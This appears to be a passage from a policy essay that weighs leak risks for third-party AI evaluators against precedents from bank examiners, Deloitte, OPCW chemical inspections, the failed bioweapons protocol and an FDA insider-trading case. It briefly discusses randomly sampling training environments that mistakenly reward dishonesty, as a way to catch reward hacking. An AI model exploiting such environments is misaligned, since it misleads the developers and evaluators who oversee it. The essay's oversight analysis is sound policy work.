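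These rules failed at the New York Fed in 2014. Rohit Bansal, an examiner there for seven years, left to work for Goldman Sachs. CFO magazine dates the move to July 2014, while Associated Press' *Ex-Goldman Sachs worker pleads guilty in New York theft case* gives April. Goldman assigned him to advise a bank he used to regulate, although the Fed had told him not to work with it until early 2015.

Between July and September 2014, Jason Gross, a former colleague still at the Fed, sent Bansal confidential documents at Bansal's request, according to the US attorney's account in NDTV. Financial Advisor reported that Gross sent about 35 documents on about 20 occasions. Bansal passed some of them to others at Goldman. When managers found out, Goldman fired him and told the regulators.

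Goldman paid far more than either man. It agreed to pay New York State's Department of Financial Services $50 million, admitted that it had failed to supervise Bansal, and accepted a three-year ban on access to certain regulatory information. In August 2016 the Fed fined it another $36.3 million and ordered it to tighten its controls. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Bansal received two years' probation, a $5,000 fine and 300 hours of community service, and Gross received a year's probation, according to Wealth Professional's *Two years’ probation after man’s reputation was “trashed on the internet”*. The Fed also banned Bansal from banking for life, as Business Standard reported, and the SEC barred him from the securities industry (BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak*).

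Bansal was still in his waiting period when Goldman gave him the work, so a waiting period is only useful if the new employer checks it. He got into trouble because he wanted the latest papers, but he also knew a lot about the bank from his years as its examiner and could have advised Goldman's client from memory with much less chance of getting caught.

The case is weak evidence about leaks to rivals, however, because the documents concerned a bank that was Goldman's client. The leak helped the bank's own adviser learn what the bank's regulator thought. The nearest AI equivalent would be an Apollo Research employee who left to advise OpenAI and got former colleagues to send their unpublished criticisms of the company.

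A case involving Deloitte's consulting arm more closely resembles the leak that AI developers fear. Standard Chartered, a British bank, had agreed with regulators to bring in an outside reviewer after problems with its money-laundering controls. Deloitte was reviewing the bank's transactions in the mid-2000s when, according to New York's Department of Financial Services, one of its employees gave Standard Chartered confidential reports that the firm had prepared for other banks. In June 2013 Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and, for one year, not to take on new work that required the department's permission to see confidential information.

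In this case Deloitte, a private reviewer paid by the bank under review, passed on other clients' documents. No AI evaluator is publicly known to have done this. The leak was discovered only because the department was investigating Standard Chartered for something else and could demand its records. Nothing in the public account suggests that the banks whose reports Deloitte shared had noticed. If an evaluator passed one AI developer's documents to another, no regulator would currently be reading the recipient's emails.

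Prosecutors may also find leaks from government harder to punish than they did in 2015. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), traders had obtained a health agency's confidential plans for payment rates. A federal appeals court in New York held that such plans weren't property or a "thing of value" under the fraud and theft laws that prosecutors had used. Bansal had pleaded guilty under the same theft law. The ruling concerned the government's own plans, so a developer's training method would probably still count as the developer's property, but a score that government testers had worked out themselves might not.

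The secrecy of bank supervision can also keep the public from learning about serious problems. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, but its customers learned this only when the Fed published its review the following month. One reason for the secrecy is that depositors who knew about such warnings might withdraw their money. An AI regulator that copied all the banking rules could stop METR from publishing the criticisms of Anthropic that it publishes now.

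### Inspectors at chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons and lets inspectors check factories that could make them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year before the Covid pandemic. Many of these plants make medicines, pesticides or plastics by secret processes. The chemical industry helped negotiate the treaty, whose rules deal with trade secrets in unusual detail.

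Under a procedure called managed access, the inspected country can limit what inspectors see. For a challenge inspection, which one country can request if it suspects another of cheating, the treaty's Verification Annex lists several ways of doing so:

- Staff can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers.
- Chemical analysis can report only whether banned chemicals or their traces are present, so that the inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes.
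- Inspectors can choose a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them.
- In exceptional cases, only one or two inspectors enter the most sensitive areas.

In return, the inspected country must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hides is unrelated to a violation. AI contracts mostly lack such a duty. Anthropic can keep its models' architecture from METR without having to prove anything about it. Under managed access, it could still hide the architecture but would have to demonstrate, for instance, how much reasoning the model could do without writing it down.

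Random selection would also suit AI well. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training environments, the simulated tasks in which it rewards a model, and 20 of them reward dishonesty by mistake. If an evaluator inspects 100 at random, each faulty environment has a 90 per cent chance of being missed, so the chance of missing all 20 is about 0.9 to the power of 20, or 12 per cent. The evaluator would therefore have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one, while the developer kept the other 900 environments secret. With only two faulty environments, the chance of finding at least one would fall to 19 per cent. The evaluator has to choose the sample, though. When OpenAI picked the first transcripts for the Hugging Face investigation, the team misunderstood an important part of what had happened.

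Under the treaty's Confidentiality Annex, inspectors may ask only for the information they need, and their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The OPCW sorts confidential material into three levels. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for their employment and five years afterwards, and a country gets 30 days' notice before any employee is cleared to see confidential information about activities on its territory. If an employee leaks information, the director-general can discipline them and waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. The organisation itself isn't liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a secret would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

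No case has become public in which an OPCW inspector passed a company's secret to a competitor. The best-known breach concerned the war in Syria. Internal documents that appeared in 2019 disputed the organisation's findings on an attack in the town of Douma the year before. An inquiry concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality. Both had already left, which limited what the OPCW could do to them. Their supporters saw them as whistleblowers, while the inquiry concluded that they had refused to accept that the evidence didn't support their views. Rules written to protect trade secrets can thus end up restricting who may disagree in public, and the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI say this happened to them too.

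Some governments trusted the system less than others. The treaty allows inspectors to send samples to approved laboratories abroad, but the U.S. law that implements it forbids samples from leaving the country. No state requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows whether managed access would protect secrets or let inspectors find weapons in a hostile inspection. The evidence that it works comes from routine inspections of companies that mostly had only business secrets to hide.

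### The inspections that never began

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors. In 2001, after more than six years of talks in Geneva, negotiators had a draft protocol that would have added them. Countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and inspectors would have made routine visits to some of them. A country could also have requested an investigation of another country. The draft included managed access.

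On 25 July 2001, Donald Mahley, the chief US negotiator, rejected the protocol. He argued that it wouldn't help to catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. American drug companies had opposed the routine visits for years. The talks collapsed soon afterwards.

Fear for trade secrets was only one reason for US opposition to the protocol, and perhaps not the main one. The United States also wanted to protect its research on defending against biological attacks. A fermenter that makes vaccines can also make anthrax, so a legitimate factory and one making weapons could look alike to a visitor. If inspectors couldn't tell them apart, even a small risk to secrets wouldn't be worth taking. Supporters replied that the protocol would at least have made cheating harder, and Britain and other countries had run practice visits that suggested managed access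 could protect companies.

The industry had more reason to worry than chemical companies did. A drug made by living cells depends on a particular strain, and anyone who took a few cells could grow more. A chemical sample can reveal what a factory makes, but it can't be used to reproduce the factory. AI is more like biology in this respect, because an algorithmic secret may be a sentence long, and anyone who learns that sentence has the whole secret.

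### The chemist who traded on drug approvals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reads drug companies' most sensitive information, including how they make their products. Its reviewers often assess competing drugs, much as METR's staff assess competing models. Under FDA rules, the agency won't confirm that a company has applied for approval of a new drug unless the company has already made this public. Federal law also makes it a crime for officials to reveal trade secrets they learn through the FDA's work, or to use them for their own benefit.

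Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist since 1996, had access to the agency's internal system for tracking drug applications. Between 2006 and 2011 he used it to trade ahead of at least 27 announcements about 19 companies, according to the SEC. He bought shares when the FDA was about to approve a drug and bet against companies that were about to get bad news. His gains and avoided losses totaled about $3.7 million.

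FDA staff have to disclose their investments, and the agency restricts the shares they can own. Liang evaded these rules by trading in other people's accounts, including his elderly mother's, and leaving them off his disclosure forms. Investigators eventually recorded his work computer's screen and saw him look up an antidepressant made by a small company called Clinical Data, whose shares he then bought. He made about $380,000 when the FDA approved the drug. In October 2011 he pleaded guilty to securities fraud and making false statements, and in March 2012 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to give up the money.

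Liang had permission to use the system, so a log of the files he opened would have looked normal. Investigators needed to compare what he read with what he bought. AI evaluators could agree to similar checks by letting a compliance officer see their brokerage records and those of their close family. Brokers record every trade, so trading on secrets is easier to prove than sharing them in a conversation with a rival's engineer.

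The temptation may be weaker in AI for now. One approval can double the price of a small drug company's shares, but one model would rarely move Google's shares that much. Anthropic and OpenAI depend more on their models, so a tester's knowledge will become much more valuable if those companies go public. Prediction markets already let people bet on which company will have the best model at the end of a month.

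No competitor is known to have learned from Liang how to make a drug. Like London, he sold or used news that would soon have been public, and we can't tell from either case how often reviewers pass on technical secrets that would otherwise stay secret for a long time.

### Which differences matter for AI

The law requires most of the reviews in these older systems. A listed company that distrusts its auditor can hire another but can't go without one. In Aobdia's study, companies changed auditors when the fear of leaks rose, but they were still audited. An AI developer with the same fear can show evaluators less or invite them later. The failed biological protocol is a closer match, because the governments facing inspections could refuse them.

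The older inspection systems have someone whose job is to look for leaks and who can demand records from the company that benefits. New York's regulator could examine Standard Chartered's papers as well as Deloitte's, and Goldman faced fines for its poor supervision of Bansal. An AI developer that hires a rival's evaluator has no comparable regulator to answer to. The rival would have to suspect a leak, sue, and persuade a judge to order the developer to hand over its documents. The punishment for leaks is probably harsh enough already, since theft of trade secrets is a federal crime in the United States with a maximum of ten years in prison, twice Liang's sentence.

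Fines on the recipient also have to be large enough to deter it. Goldman's two penalties came to $86.3 million. A company that expected regulators to catch one leak in ten would expect to pay an average of about $8.6 million per leak, before counting the damage to its reputation. That might deter a bank from taking a few documents about a client, but a training method that put an AI developer months ahead could be worth many times as much.

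AI secrets also lose their value much faster than most of the secrets in these cases. Goldman's first settlement came 13 months after the leak stopped. The top place on Epoch AI's index has recently changed hands after a median of seven weeks, a rate that would mean about eight changes in those 13 months. Deloitte's penalty came several years after its leak. A court order to stop using a leaked release date or test score would be pointless by the time a judge signed it, although the threat of a later fine could still discourage the leak.

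Some protections can be less burdensome in AI testing because the secrets soon lose their value. An OPCW inspector must keep secrets for five years after leaving because a chemical process can stay valuable that long. A few months would be enough for an AI tester who knows only scores and release dates. A drug company has to show regulators its manufacturing secrets while they are still valuable, but an AI developer could let an evaluator publish sensitive results after a fixed delay, as METR did when it reported on four companies' internal models in May 2026.

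Training methods are especially hard to protect. They stay sensitive longer than test scores, they can be described in a sentence, and an evaluator may need them to explain why a model misbehaves. None of the older inspection systems solves that combination of problems. A chemical plant can cover a control panel, and a bank examiner can leave documents behind, but inspectors and examiners still leave with what they understood. The auditing studies suggest that some of that knowledge will reach other clients even when nobody breaks a rule.
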